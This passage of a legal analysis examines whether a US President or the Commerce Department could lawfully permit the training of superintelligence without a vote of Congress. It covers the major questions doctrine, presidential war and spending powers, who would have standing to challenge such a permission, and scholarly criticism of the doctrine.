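Gorsuch objected that Kavanaugh's exception has no clear limit. He argued that climate change and the COVID-19 pandemic were international problems too, so *West Virginia* and the vaccine case might have qualified as foreign affairs cases. Kavanaugh answered that nobody agrees on what counts as an independent presidential power, and that a test based on such powers would be chaotic.

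Gorsuch's argument is stronger when applied to AI. An official can describe almost any decision about frontier models as part of a race with China, and if that were enough, the exception would cover nearly all of them. But Kavanaugh's reasoning may not extend that far. He stressed that the tariffs fell on goods from abroad and that IEEPA expressly concerns foreign threats. An order approving a training run in Texas under a general product safety law would involve neither foreign goods nor a statute about foreign threats.

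### Why AI is different from tariffs

Roberts wrote that the doctrine's concerns apply "with particular force" to taxing and spending, Congress's power of the purse. An order that permits or restricts an AI system raises no revenue, so a later court could treat the tariff case as a ruling about taxes with little bearing on AI.

This helps a President less than it might appear to, because the cases on power plants, evictions and workplace vaccines did not involve taxes either. The Constitution also gives Congress the power to regulate business between the states, and the President has no matching power over private companies. Gorsuch cited the scholar Jefferson Powell for the view that the President cannot regulate foreign commerce on his own authority either. On that view, Commerce's June 2026 order against Anthropic rested entirely on statute, and Gorsuch would probably have applied the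 doctrine in full. Kavanaugh would probably have treated the order as a foreign affairs measure and read the export law without applying the doctrine. The dispute could return because, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, Commerce reserved the right to restore the licensing requirement if Anthropic breaks its commitments.

The ruling also left the rest of IEEPA intact. Roberts did not define the limits of the power to regulate imports, and nobody disputed that the President may still use embargoes and quotas. President Biden used the Act in 2023 to seek reports from cloud companies whose foreign customers train large AI models. A President could go further by blocking foreign investment in an AI laboratory and then licensing particular deals, which would be a kind of formal permission. But the Act covers only transactions with a foreign interest, and it exempts "informational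 materials", which helped TikTok persuade a federal judge to halt Trump's attempted ban in 2020. The Act would give a President little power over a laboratory with American staff and investors.

### The government as builder or buyer

The President has a stronger legal position when the government builds a system for its own use, because he commands the armed forces. But the Supreme Court has refused to extend that power to private industry.

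In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize and run most of the country's steel mills. Steelworkers were about to strike, and Truman feared that the army would run short of weapons. No statute authorized the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected such a power five years earlier. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the Court ruled against Truman by six to three. Justice Jackson's concurring opinion has become the standard account of presidential power. He wrote that a President's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against Congress's will.

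*Youngstown* makes it hard to argue that the war power alone lets a President decide what private laboratories may build. But Truman seized steel mills over their owners' objections, while a company that agrees to build a system for the Pentagon gives up nothing against its will. Congress has also long authorized the Pentagon to buy equipment and pay for research, so an ordinary contract falls in Jackson's strongest category of presidential power. By July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and Congress did not vote on any of them individually.

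Such a project would still need an appropriation, but the appropriation might not have to name it. Congress usually provides money for broad categories, such as defence research. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review how an agency divides a lump sum, as long as the agency spends it on the purposes Congress set. Committee reports often list individual projects, but they are not law. The Pentagon must generally notify the defence committees 30 days before starting a new secret programme, but the committees do not have to vote on it. During the Second World War, Congress provided about $2 billion for the atomic bomb, though only a few of its leaders knew what the money was for.

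Cost might force Congress to vote anyway. The Pentagon's research budget was roughly $140 billion in 2025, so a project costing tens of billions of dollars a year would be hard to fund without new money. The Constitution also limits army appropriations to two years, so opponents get regular chances to add a ban on the project. Congress used such a ban to end American combat in Indochina in 1973. As Kavanaugh observed, one chamber alone can insist on such limits before it approves the money. A private developer can continue during a deadlock in Congress, but a government project can eventually run out of money, though temporary spending laws usually keep existing programmes going.

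A President who took the money from another account would have a weaker legal case. In 2019 Congress gave Trump much less than he wanted for a wall on the Mexican border, so he moved billions of dollars from military accounts to build more of it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in 2020 that one of these transfers was unlawful, partly because Congress had refused the money. The Supreme Court had already let construction continue during the lawsuit, so the ruling came too late to stop much of the work.

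The government also weakens its position when it uses contracts to regulate companies. In September 2021 Biden ordered federal contractors to have their staff vaccinated against COVID-19, relying on a 1949 law about efficient purchasing. The Fifth and Eleventh Circuits ruled against him, partly because of the major questions doctrine. The Ninth Circuit held that the doctrine does not apply to the President, but later vacated its decision because the mandate had ended. The Ninth Circuit's view has become harder to defend since the tariff case, in which three Justices applied the doctrine to the President and Kavanaugh did not claim that Presidents are generally exempt.

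### Which facts would matter

The hypothetical Commerce order would look domestic if the Secretary relied on a product safety law and the company trained the system in the United States and planned to sell it to the public. Merely adding a paragraph about China would not change that. He would do better with a statute that Congress wrote about foreign threats, specific intelligence findings, and an order limited to something that crosses a border, such as sharing a model's weights with a laboratory in an allied country. An emergency declaration would add little, because Roberts's group rejects an exception for emergencies and Kagan's group would still look to the statute's words.

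A Pentagon project would be easiest to defend if the system were for military use, the money came from a suitable appropriation, and the contract governed only the work the Pentagon was paying for. It would be harder to defend if the contractor could sell the same system commercially, since the Pentagon would be helping to put superintelligence on the market under a law about buying weapons. It would be harder still if officials used the contract to exempt the contractor's other business from a safety rule. A court would probably see that as regulation and ask for a statute that authorizes it.

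The President's power to build superintelligence would depend most on whether Congress had banned it. A President who defied a ban would be in Jackson's weakest category, and would have to show that the Constitution gave him a power Congress could not limit. But a ban on what any "person" may build might not apply to the Pentagon, because courts presume that the word excludes the federal government unless the statute indicates otherwise. To stop a government project as well, Congress would need to name federal agencies and their contractors in the ban.

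## Who could challenge a federal permission in court

Federal judges review agency decisions only when someone sues. The Constitution lets them decide only "Cases" and "Controversies", so whoever sues must have standing, a personal stake in the result. If the Secretary of Commerce permitted a company to build superintelligence without the power to do so, and nobody had standing to challenge his order, the company could still rely on it.

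Justice Scalia summarized standing as the question "What's it to you?" The plaintiff must have suffered a concrete injury, or be likely to suffer one soon. The conduct the plaintiff complains of must be the likely cause, and a court must be able to provide a remedy.

A company that Commerce turned down could easily show standing to sue, because the refusal would stop its own project. People who object to an approval would have a harder time showing standing, because the approval does not require them to do anything.

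### The abortion pill case

The Supreme Court's decision in *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) shows how hard it is to challenge a federal permission in court. The agency had approved mifepristone, a drug that ends early pregnancies, in 2000. In 2016 it allowed use up to ten weeks of pregnancy instead of seven, let nurse practitioners prescribe the drug, and cut the required visits from three to one. In 2021 it stopped enforcing the requirement for that one visit. Four medical associations and several doctors who oppose abortion sued.

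None of the plaintiffs prescribed or used the drug. The doctors argued that looser rules would send more women with complications to emergency rooms, where doctors might have to complete abortions against their consciences. They also expected to have less time for other patients and perhaps to pay more for insurance. The associations pointed to the money they had spent on studies and petitions against the agency's decisions.

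All nine Justices ruled against them. Kavanaugh wrote that federal law already lets doctors refuse to take part in abortions, and that the financial injuries were too speculative. He warned that if a doctor could challenge a lax safety rule because it might bring her more patients, firefighters could challenge looser building codes, and teachers in border states could challenge immigration policy. The associations also could not gain standing by spending money on their own campaign. Kavanaugh rejected the argument that these plaintiffs should be allowed to sue because nobody else could, writing that some issues may be left to the political process.

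A group that campaigns against superintelligence would have the same difficulty. Neither good reasons nor published research would give it standing, so it would need a member who personally had standing.

### The licence that Texas could not challenge

A statute can bar people from suing even if they have a concrete injury. In the Supreme Court case *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the state and the landowner Fasken had a lot at stake because the Commission had licensed a nuclear waste site in the Texas oilfields. But under the Hobbs Act of 1950, only a "party aggrieved" by the Commission's licensing order may go to court. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) is broader and uses the word "person" instead of "party".

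Kavanaugh, writing for six Justices, held that a party is either the applicant or someone whom the Commission has admitted to its licensing proceeding. Texas had submitted comments but never asked to join. Fasken had asked, but the Commission refused and the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal. Neither was a party, so the Court reversed the Fifth Circuit without reaching the merits.

As a fallback, Texas and Fasken argued that a court can always stop an agency from acting entirely outside its powers. Kavanaugh kept such claims very narrow, requiring that the agency have violated a specific prohibition in a statute and that the plaintiff have had no other adequate route to court. He quoted a lower court's comparison of these claims to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football. A major questions challenge would fit this route poorly, because the challenger argues that Congress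 never clearly granted a power, rather than that Congress specifically forbade its use.

Gorsuch, joined by Thomas and Alito, dissented and would have held the licence unlawful. He read the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 much as Judge Ho had in the Fifth Circuit. The Commission relied on general words at the end of the 1954 Act's lists of permitted uses, but he thought these covered only similar, productive uses and not storage. He concluded that it "belongs to Congress, not the agency, to assess those risks". He relied on ordinary statutory interpretation and did not invoke the major questions doctrine. He also objected that the Commission could now choose who could sue it. The Regulatory Review's *A Merits Non-Dodge* (2025) similarly observes that the majority shielded licensing decisions from outside challenges.

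Kavanaugh replied that about 50 years of practice supported the Commission. He added that if the 1954 Act did not cover spent fuel at all, private companies would not need a licence to store it. Gorsuch answered that the 1982 Act would still restrict them. A challenger to the Commerce order could not give Gorsuch's answer to Kavanaugh's second point, because Congress has passed no law restricting superintelligence.

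The Commerce order would probably come under the APA, so a challenger would not need to have taken part in Commerce's proceedings. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from judicial review under the APA. That leaves constitutional claims and the claim, which rarely succeeds, that an agency acted far outside its statutory powers. Before Commerce lifted its export controls on Anthropic's models, the company agreed to steps against the misuse of Fable 5's cyber abilities, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). Anyone who thought those steps too weak would have had almost no way to challenge the decision in court.

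### When the agency does nothing, or nothing official

An agency's decision to leave a company alone is even harder to challenge in court. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of certain drugs in lethal injections, arguing that this use violated federal drug law. The agency declined, and they sued. The Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, unless Congress has limited the agency's discretion and given judges meaningful standards to apply. Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that an agency has to decide how to use limited staff, and that it does not coerce anyone by declining to act. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review of Actions Legally Committed to an Agency’s Discretion* explains that a very broadly worded statute may leave judges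 with "no law to apply" when they review an agency's choice.

If a rule forbade training superintelligence and Commerce ignored a company that broke it, *Heckler* would probably defeat any lawsuit against Commerce. A published order clearing the company would be easier to challenge, because it would change what the company may lawfully do. *Heckler* also left open whether courts could review a non-enforcement policy so extreme that the agency had abdicated its duties.

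An opponent could instead petition an agency to write a rule against superintelligence. Courts can review a refusal, as *Massachusetts v. EPA* established for greenhouse gases, but they defer heavily to the agency's reasons. The petitioner would also need standing and a statute that gives the agency power over AI.

The government's voluntary review of frontier models raises a separate problem, because the APA generally allows suits only over final agency action. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the agency must have finished deciding, and its decision must settle someone's rights or obligations or have other legal consequences. The "green light" for GPT-5.6 had no legal effect, so it probably fails this test. Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) describes the review as backed by the threat of immediate export controls, but a threat that the government has not carried out is hard to challenge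 as a final decision. Commerce's June letter to Anthropic, by contrast, required the company to comply within 90 minutes.

The review could be easier to challenge if Commerce promised not to impose export controls on models that passed, because passing might then count as final agency action. In *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016), the Court let a company contest the Corps's finding that its land contained federally protected waters. The opposite finding would have protected the company from government enforcement for five years, so the Court held that the Corps's finding had legal consequences and was final agency action.

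Secrecy is a more basic obstacle, since people cannot challenge a decision they have not heard of. One way around it is to request records under the Freedom of Information Act. Anyone whose request an agency refuses may sue for the documents without showing any other harm. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Protect Democracy is suing to enforce such a request.

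A permission signed by the President could also be harder to challenge. The APA does not cover him, so people who object to a presidential order usually sue the officials who carry it out, as the importers did over the tariffs. If an order merely lets a company proceed, officials may have nothing to carry out, leaving challengers with no official to sue.

### Five people who might sue

Suppose the Secretary publishes his order under an ordinary statute, and five plaintiffs sue, each arguing that the decision belonged to Congress.

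The first possible challenger is a citizen who fears that the system will cause a catastrophe. Sharing that danger with 330 million other people does not automatically defeat her claim, but she must show that the harm is likely, not speculative. Courts have sometimes accepted small risks as sufficient. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit let the Natural Resources Defense Council challenge exemptions from a ban on methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The added lifetime risk of skin cancer was only about 1 in 200,000, but the group had nearly half a million members, so a few would probably fall ill. Nobody has a comparable calculation for superintelligence. Experts' estimates of the risk differ enormously and rest mostly on judgement, so a judge would probably dismiss her case.

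She would have a stronger claim to standing if she lived beside the data centre. In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), people living near two planned nuclear plants challenged a law that capped the industry's liability for accidents. The Court accepted their standing because of the immediate effects of running the plants, such as warmer lakes, and did not need to rely on the danger of a meltdown. A neighbour who breathes exhaust from a data centre's gas turbines might make a similar argument, but she would have to show that the turbines would run less without the Commerce order. That would be difficult if the company could use the same computers to train something else.

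A rival company has the best chance. In *National Credit Union Administration v. First National Bank* (1998), banks successfully challenged an agency's decision to let credit unions sign up customers from many unrelated employers. The banks could sue because they were likely to lose business. A rival AI developer could make the same argument against an order that let a competitor sell a far better product, though the loss would be less immediate if the order covered only training. The rival must also show that the statute at least arguably protects its interests, a test that courts apply leniently. The bigger problem is that a rival may not want to sue. It might prefer to ask Commerce for an order of its own, and it would have little reason to establish that such orders are unlawful.

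Customers can also sue over the regulation of their suppliers, but they usually want fewer restrictions. Legion, which sued over the controls on Anthropic's models, told the court that it had "lost the latest tool at the center of its development", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. It would have welcomed a permission from Commerce. No judge ruled on whether Legion had standing.

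The third plaintiff, a worker, says that the system will take her job. The D.C. Circuit has let American technology workers challenge a rule that allowed foreign graduates to stay and work in the United States, because the rule brought more competitors into their job market. Her injury depends on more steps. The company must build the system and sell it, and her employer must buy it and decide that it no longer needs her. An order that allowed sales to employers in her trade would make this chain much shorter. If she has already lost her job, she must show that this system was responsible and not one of the many models that needed no permission.

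A state's chances of being allowed to sue depend on what it stands to lose. Missouri could challenge the student loan plan because a state-created loan company would have lost about $44 million a year in fees. Massachusetts could sue EPA because rising seas were taking its coastal land. But in *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Court did not let two states challenge federal guidelines on which immigrants to arrest, although the states said the guidelines cost them money. Higher unemployment payments after a permission for superintelligence would look more like those costs than like Missouri's fees. A state that had banned superintelligence would have a much better chance if Commerce claimed to override the ban, since the state would lose the power to enforce its own law. It might not need to sue Commerce, because it could prosecute the company, which would then have to argue that the federal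 order protected it.

Members of Congress have one of the weakest claims to sue when an agency makes a decision that belongs to Congress. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), six members challenged a law that let the President cancel individual spending items after signing them. The Court held that a loss of legislative power, shared by every member, was too abstract an injury. Three years later the D.C. Circuit dismissed a suit by 31 members of the House over the bombing of Yugoslavia, reasoning that they could still pass a law or cut off the money.

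A whole chamber of Congress may have a better chance. In 2020 the D.C. Circuit let the House sue over the border wall because the President had allegedly spent money Congress had refused him. The Supreme Court set that ruling aside after the dispute had ended. Even if other courts follow the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, the Commerce order spends no public money, so the House's only complaint would be that an official had misread a statute.

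### What a winner could obtain

If the rival company wins, the court's injunction may go only as far as necessary to give the company complete relief. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a case about the President's order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States, the Supreme Court held by six to three that federal judges probably lack the power to issue injunctions that protect everyone in the country.

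This would not help Commerce much. Justice Barrett gave the example of someone who sues a neighbour for playing loud music at night. If the judge orders the neighbour to turn it off, the whole street benefits, because the neighbour cannot turn it off for one house alone. The Commerce order permits one training run by one company, so a judge likewise cannot stop it for the rival alone. *CASA* also left open whether the APA's instruction to "set aside" unlawful action lets judges cancel it for everyone.

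The limit matters more when companies are the plaintiffs. If an agency banned all such training and one company won an injunction, the ban might still bind its competitors until they sued too.

The rival's greater difficulty is time. The Fifth Circuit took almost two years to strike down the licence for the Texas waste site, and a company could finish training a system in less than one. To stop the training sooner, the rival would need a preliminary order, which usually requires showing harm that money could not repair later. A judge who ruled after the training was complete could cancel the permission, but the system, and perhaps copies of it, would already exist.

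### Rights to sue that Congress creates

Congress could make lawsuits easier by including a right to sue in an authorizing statute, but it cannot give everyone standing. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit reporting company had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. Federal law allowed them to seek damages, but the Supreme Court held, five to four, that only the 1,853 whose reports the company had sent to other businesses had standing. The majority required a harm closely related to one that American courts have traditionally recognized, and said that Congress cannot create an injury simply by passing a law. Thomas, joined by the three liberal Justices, argued in dissent that the violation of a right Congress gives to a particular person should be enough for standing.

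A clause allowing "any person" to challenge a permission for superintelligence would help people who already have a concrete injury, but not a citizen who only fears the technology. The Endangered Species Act has a similar clause, and in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) the Court still required a concrete injury. Congress could also say that it meant to protect competitors and workers, which would remove any doubt about whether their interests count.

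Congress could also require the regulator to publish its safety assessment before permitting a system. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Court let voters sue for information about political spending that they said the law required a lobbying group to disclose. A citizen with a similar right to the assessment might be able to sue if the regulator withheld it, though winning would get her the document and not necessarily stop the project.

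Congress could also let private people sue companies on the government's behalf and keep part of the money, as the False Claims Act does for people who expose fraud against the government. The Supreme Court accepted in 2000 that such a person has standing, because Congress has in effect assigned him part of the government's own claim. Under a similar law, an engineer who discovered that her employer was training superintelligence without permission could sue for a share of the penalty. In 2024, however, a federal judge in Florida held that the False Claims Act's version is unconstitutional because it gives government power to people who were not properly appointed. Such a law also would not help anyone contest a permission that the regulator had granted, because it would apply only when a company lacked permission.

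Who could sue would depend heavily on the review procedure Congress chose. If it modelled an AI regulator on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and applied the Hobbs Act, a competitor with obvious losses could be barred from suing because the regulator had refused to admit it to the hearing. Congress could prevent this by letting any injured person sue, whether or not they had taken part in the proceeding.

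## The case against resting the demand on these doctrines

A challenger with standing would still have to rely on the major questions doctrine, which most scholars who write about it criticize. They have written mainly about power plants, vaccines and student loans, but their objections matter to anyone who wants Congress to vote on superintelligence. If the legal demand for a vote rests entirely on this doctrine, the demand weakens whenever the Supreme Court narrows the doctrine.

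### How the doctrine grew

Levin's *The Major Questions Doctrine* (California Law Review, 2024) argues that the Court never properly justified the doctrine and instead overstated what its earlier cases had decided. Levin, a law professor, expects the doctrine to matter less after the tariff ruling.

His history starts with the tobacco case of 2000. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor gave several reasons for thinking the case unusual. One was that the Food and Drug Administration had told Congress for decades that it had no power over tobacco, and Congress had passed its own cigarette-labelling laws on that understanding. The size of the issue was only one of her reasons, and she raised it near the end of the opinion, after reaching her result by ordinary interpretation. She also quoted a 1986 article in which Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, wrote that Congress was more likely to have answered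 "major questions" itself. Breyer was discussing when judges should defer to an agency's reading of a statute, and he proposed no presumption against the agency's power.

For some years the major questions doctrine did little more than limit deference to agencies. It became a demand for clear authorization in the eviction and vaccine cases, which both reached the Court as emergency applications. The Court ruled on evictions six days after it received the application, without hearing argument, and on the vaccine rule six days after argument. According to Levin, the Court did not explain in either majority opinion why an agency should need clearer words than usual. He also thinks Gorsuch made too much of the 1897 railway case, because the Court there required clear language only for the power to set rates.

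In the student loan case, Barrett answered the charge that the Court had invented the doctrine, writing that it appears in decisions going back at least 40 years. Levin concedes that by then the Court had several precedents that directly supported it. A trial judge who hears a challenge to the Commerce order must follow those precedents, however they came about. The doctrine's weak history matters more at the Supreme Court, which can narrow a rule it has never fully explained.

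### What counts as major

The Justices have often explained why a particular question is major, but Levin could not find one sentence in their opinions that identifies a question that is not major. They also have not said whether political importance is enough without economic importance, or how specific the statute's authorization must be.

Two vaccine cases decided on the same day in January 2022 show how hard it can be to tell why the major questions doctrine stops one rule and not another. The Court blocked a vaccine-or-test rule for large employers but allowed a rule requiring vaccination for staff at health facilities funded by Medicare and Medicaid. Thomas dissented from the second ruling and invoked the doctrine because millions of health workers could lose their jobs. The majority did not respond to that argument, so it is unclear whether it thought the question was not major or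 Congress had authorized the rule clearly enough.

Levin admits that many legal tests require judgement and that new ones often start out vague. The vagueness may do little harm in the case of superintelligence itself, since few judges would call the decision to approve it minor. It would cause more trouble for the approvals that come before. If a regulator approved a series of frontier models, each somewhat more capable than the last, neither the regulator nor the companies could tell which approval was the first to need clear authorization from Congress, and a court might not rule on the question until long after the company had trained the model.

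Lower courts have had the same difficulty. Natasha Brunstein, a lawyer who reviewed their decisions in the first year after *West Virginia*, reported in 2023 that judges were applying the doctrine in very different ways. Counting wins and losses would also miss part of the doctrine's effect. Tobia and colleagues, three law professors who have tested the doctrine's assumptions by experiment, write that it has changed how people frame challenges to agencies and even whether they bring them. An agency that expects to lose may also decide not to issue a rule.

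### Separation of powers and the founding era

Gorsuch's defence of the major questions doctrine, that it protects Congress's constitutional role as lawmaker, does not depend on how often Congress delegates. Levin answers that this reasoning is too broad. Gorsuch's arguments about broad consent, stable laws and protection for minorities apply to every delegation, large or small, and by one estimate 99% of major statutes enacted between 1947 and 2016 delegated something to an agency. The arguments do not explain why an ordinary reading of the statute is enough for small questions but not for large ones.

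Scholars disagree about whether the Constitution originally limited Congress's power to delegate. *Delegation at the Founding* (2021), by Julian Davis Mortenson and Nicholas Bagley, argues that the founders had no rule against delegating legislative power. It cites a 1790 law that required a licence to trade with Native American tribes and made licensed traders follow whatever rules the President prescribed. Ilan Wurman's reply, *Nondelegation at the Founding* (2021), argues that most of the broad early grants concerned foreign relations, territories or public benefits, not the private conduct of citizens at home. It also argues that some members of the early Congresses did believe in a limit. In 1791, for instance, members of the House objected that letting the President choose the routes of post roads would give away legislative power, and the House rejected the proposal. Critics answer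 that members had obvious political reasons to keep control of the routes.

The dispute is still open, but even if Wurman is right, he has shown only that Congress may not delegate too much power. Gorsuch also needs a reason for courts to treat important subjects differently, and he takes one from Chief Justice John Marshall's opinion in *Wayman v. Southard* (1825), which distinguished "important subjects" from matters of "less interest". Levin points out that Marshall made the remark in passing, in a case about court procedure, and that the Supreme Court has never used it to identify a subject that Congress must settle itself.

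### What congressional drafters say they intend

Roberts and Barrett also make a factual claim, that Congress normally means to decide major questions itself. The best evidence on this is in Gluck and Bressman's *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (2013). In 2011 and 2012 they asked 137 congressional staff members who draft legislation the same 171 questions. The staff came from 26 committees and the professional drafting offices, with both parties and both chambers about equally represented.

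One survey question asked which kinds of gaps or ambiguities drafters intend an agency to fill. The details of implementation were included by 99%, and matters within the agency's expertise by 93%. Only 38% included questions of major economic significance, and 28% included major policy questions. A review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss recent scholarship, cites these results as support for the Court's intuition, since more than 60% said that Congress does not intend to delegate major policy questions. Kavanaugh cited the survey in favour of the major questions doctrine when he was an appeals judge.

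Levin doubts that the survey numbers can support this conclusion. The question did not define "major" or specify how often Congress must delegate such questions for a drafter to answer yes. He also thinks some of the staff were describing what they would like to do rather than what they do. Gluck and Bressman partly share that worry, because drafters may not want to admit that they leave hard choices to others. Manning (2015) has a more basic objection. He finds the survey illuminating but does not think it overcomes the long-standing doubt that a legislature of hundreds of people has a single intention for judges to discover.

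The survey supports the claim that drafters would rather settle big questions in the statute, but it gives much less support to the rule the Court now applies. When Gluck and Bressman did their interviews, the doctrine was mainly a reason for judges not to defer to agencies, and most of the drafters were unaware of rules that require Congress to use especially clear words. A committee could therefore have meant to give an agency a large power and still have failed the test, without knowing the test existed. The drafters also said they would rather have difficult questions returned to Congress than resolved by judges, which gives some support to those who want a vote.

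The drafters treated major policy and agency expertise as separate categories, but a decision to license a very advanced model would fall into both. The interviews cannot show which would have mattered more to the drafters. The interviews also provide little direct evidence about the Congresses that passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 and the Atomic Energy Act in 1954.

### How ordinary people read instructions

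Barrett prefers to ask how a reasonable reader would understand a delegation. She uses the example of a babysitter with a credit card to argue that people naturally read broad instructions with limits in mind. Wurman similarly argues that people need clearer wording before they act on a text when a mistake would have serious consequences.

Tobia, Walters and Slocum (2024), in *Major Questions, Common Sense?*, tested both ideas on ordinary Americans, using the defenders' own examples. For Wurman's argument they used a story that philosophers have long debated. Bob and his wife drive past their bank on a Friday, see long queues and consider coming back the next day. Bob went there on a Saturday two weeks earlier, and says he knows the bank will be open. In one version, little depends on when they deposit the money. In the other, the couple have written a large and important cheque that will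 bounce unless they deposit the money before Monday.

The experiment recruited 501 people online, and the analysis covered the 469 who passed the attention checks. Higher stakes made people slightly less willing to say that Bob knew. In the low-stakes version 95% agreed that he did, compared with 86% in the high-stakes version. On a stricter question, the figures were 78% and 66%. Each participant then read one of four notices about the bank's opening hours, ranging from a plain statement that it opens on Saturdays to a vague reference to regular business hours, and said whether it was clear. The stakes made no detectable difference to the answers for any of the four notices.

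This is a problem for Wurman, because a judge applying the doctrine asks whether a text is clear, not whether Bob knows something. But the experiment could have missed a small effect, since about 59 people saw each of its eight combinations of story and notice. Bob was also risking his own money on a simple fact, and people might be more demanding when deciding whether an official may take risks on behalf of millions of others.

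Tobia and colleagues tested Barrett's babysitter example by asking people about different ways of following the instruction to make sure the children have fun. People's views on whether an outing was reasonable did not match their views on whether it broke the instruction. They read the instruction broadly, even where Barrett thinks common sense would narrow it. Levin adds that using a babysitter as the example may skew the answer, since parents who send their children to boarding school expect the school to have broad discretion.

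Defenders dispute what these results show. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, argues that people do expect clearer authorization for broad grants of power than for narrow ones. Squitieri argues in *Placing Legal Context in Context* that the experiments miss Barrett's point about the legal setting of a delegation. Someone reading an Act of Congress knows, or should know, that the Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress, but people don't use that knowledge to interpret a note for a babysitter.

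Squitieri's reply saves the argument but makes Barrett's position harder to distinguish from Gorsuch's. If the limit comes from the Constitution and not from ordinary speech, defenders have to justify it as a constitutional value, which reopens the dispute about delegation. Tobia and colleagues accept that their evidence does not refute such a defence, but the evidence does make it much harder to claim that the doctrine merely describes how people talk.

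### Whether Congress keeps hold of what it delegates

*Does the Major Questions Doctrine Get Congress Right?* (Postell 2024) draws on political science instead of surveys. Many scholars have long held that legislators delegate to escape responsibility. They vote for clean air or safe workplaces, leave an agency to impose the costs, and then help constituents who complain about the agency. If this fully explained delegation, Congress would be most eager to delegate major questions, which is the opposite of what the doctrine assumes.

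Postell thinks this account is incomplete. Congress has also supervised agencies by controlling their budgets, renewing their programmes, questioning their officials and requiring them to hear from affected groups. Until the Supreme Court ended the practice in 1983, many statutes let a single chamber veto an agency's decision. Postell rewrites Barrett's example so that the parents hand over the card but also tell the babysitter to consult other parents before important decisions and to report back regularly. He concludes that the doctrine is broadly right that Congress does not simply give major questions away, but that courts should not apply the same presumption to every statute, because Congress delegates in different ways at different times.

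Postell's evidence shows that Congress wanted to supervise agencies, but not that it wanted judges to read its grants narrowly, since Congress could give an agency broad discretion and still want regular reports on how the agency used it. But Postell also notes that Congress now uses these controls much less than it did when it passed most regulatory statutes. In June 2026 it lost another control, when the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the President. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) describes the ruling as the end of a ninety-year settlement. The President may now hold, in practice, powers that Congress gave to semi-independent commissions. This is a good reason to read old grants carefully when somebody uses them for something as consequential as superintelligence, but it would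 apply equally if the Court had never adopted the major questions doctrine.

### Expert agencies and a Congress that seldom acts

Critics object on practical grounds that the doctrine sends decisions to Congress, which rarely makes them. Levin cites the political scientist Sarah Binder, who has found that deadlock in Congress has become steadily more frequent. In one survey, 76% of experienced senior congressional staff disagreed that Congress "currently functions as a democratic legislature should". Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Congress can pass tax and spending measures by simple majority, but it can rarely use that route to change what a regulator may do.

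Gorsuch argues that the framers made lawmaking difficult on purpose. Levin replies that they required two chambers and a President's signature, but did not create the modern filibuster or today's party divisions. William Eskridge, a leading scholar of legislation, supported a version of the doctrine in 2016 because he expected Congress, agencies and courts to work out major policies together. After the vaccine ruling, he and a co-author called the Court's approach judicial activism.

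Caputo applies a similar criticism to technology. In his account, governments have hired experts to deal with complicated technologies since the railways, but judges, legislators and the public could not follow what the experts were doing. He agrees with the Supreme Court that accountability has suffered, but thinks its recent rulings, including those on major questions, weaken expert government just as advanced AI makes it more necessary.

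Agencies are not always quick either. Caputo notes that EPA's recent revision of its limit on fine particles in the air took three years and drew 700,000 comments, though it changed only one number. Several generations of frontier models could appear in that time. So the fair comparison is between a slow agency and a slower Congress. When an agency does act quickly, it may use means that give outsiders little chance to object, such as the June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

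Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI models. In 2025 it did pass the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Only two members of the House voted against it. Congress can also act quickly. In 2024 it took about six weeks from the first House vote to enact a law forcing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose access to the American market, although Trump then put off enforcing it for about a year. These laws dealt with a definite harm or a foreign owner, and members of both parties already agreed on what to do. Superintelligence is a harder case because legislators disagree about how dangerous it is and whether it is possible.

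Party divisions may be less of an obstacle here than Levin's argument suggests. He argues that major questions tend to arise where the parties are furthest apart, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 against blocking state AI laws, and the signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence are politically mixed. Congress might manage a vote, but nobody can count on one before a developer is ready.

### What remains without the doctrines

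If the Supreme Court abandoned the major questions doctrine, the Secretary who used a product safety law to license superintelligence would probably still lose. Under *Loper Bright*, a judge would seek the statute's best reading, and a law about defective products is a poor source of authority to approve a superhuman AI system. The tariff case is a good precedent for this approach, since Kagan reached her conclusion there without the doctrine. Levin, in The Regulatory Review, sees nothing in Roberts's opinion to suggest he would have decided any part of the case differently without it. Roberts also wrote in the student loan case that the text alone was enough to defeat the plan.

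The difference would appear in closer cases. A law that lets a regulator license advanced models, but does not mention superintelligence, might cover it on the best reading and still fall short of clear authorization. So might a broad grant to do what is "appropriate" for national defence. In such cases, someone who wants Congress to decide would lose a real advantage, but an agency that wanted to stop a dangerous training run under an existing law could defend its order more easily. People who want a prohibition first and a vote afterwards might gain more than they lost.

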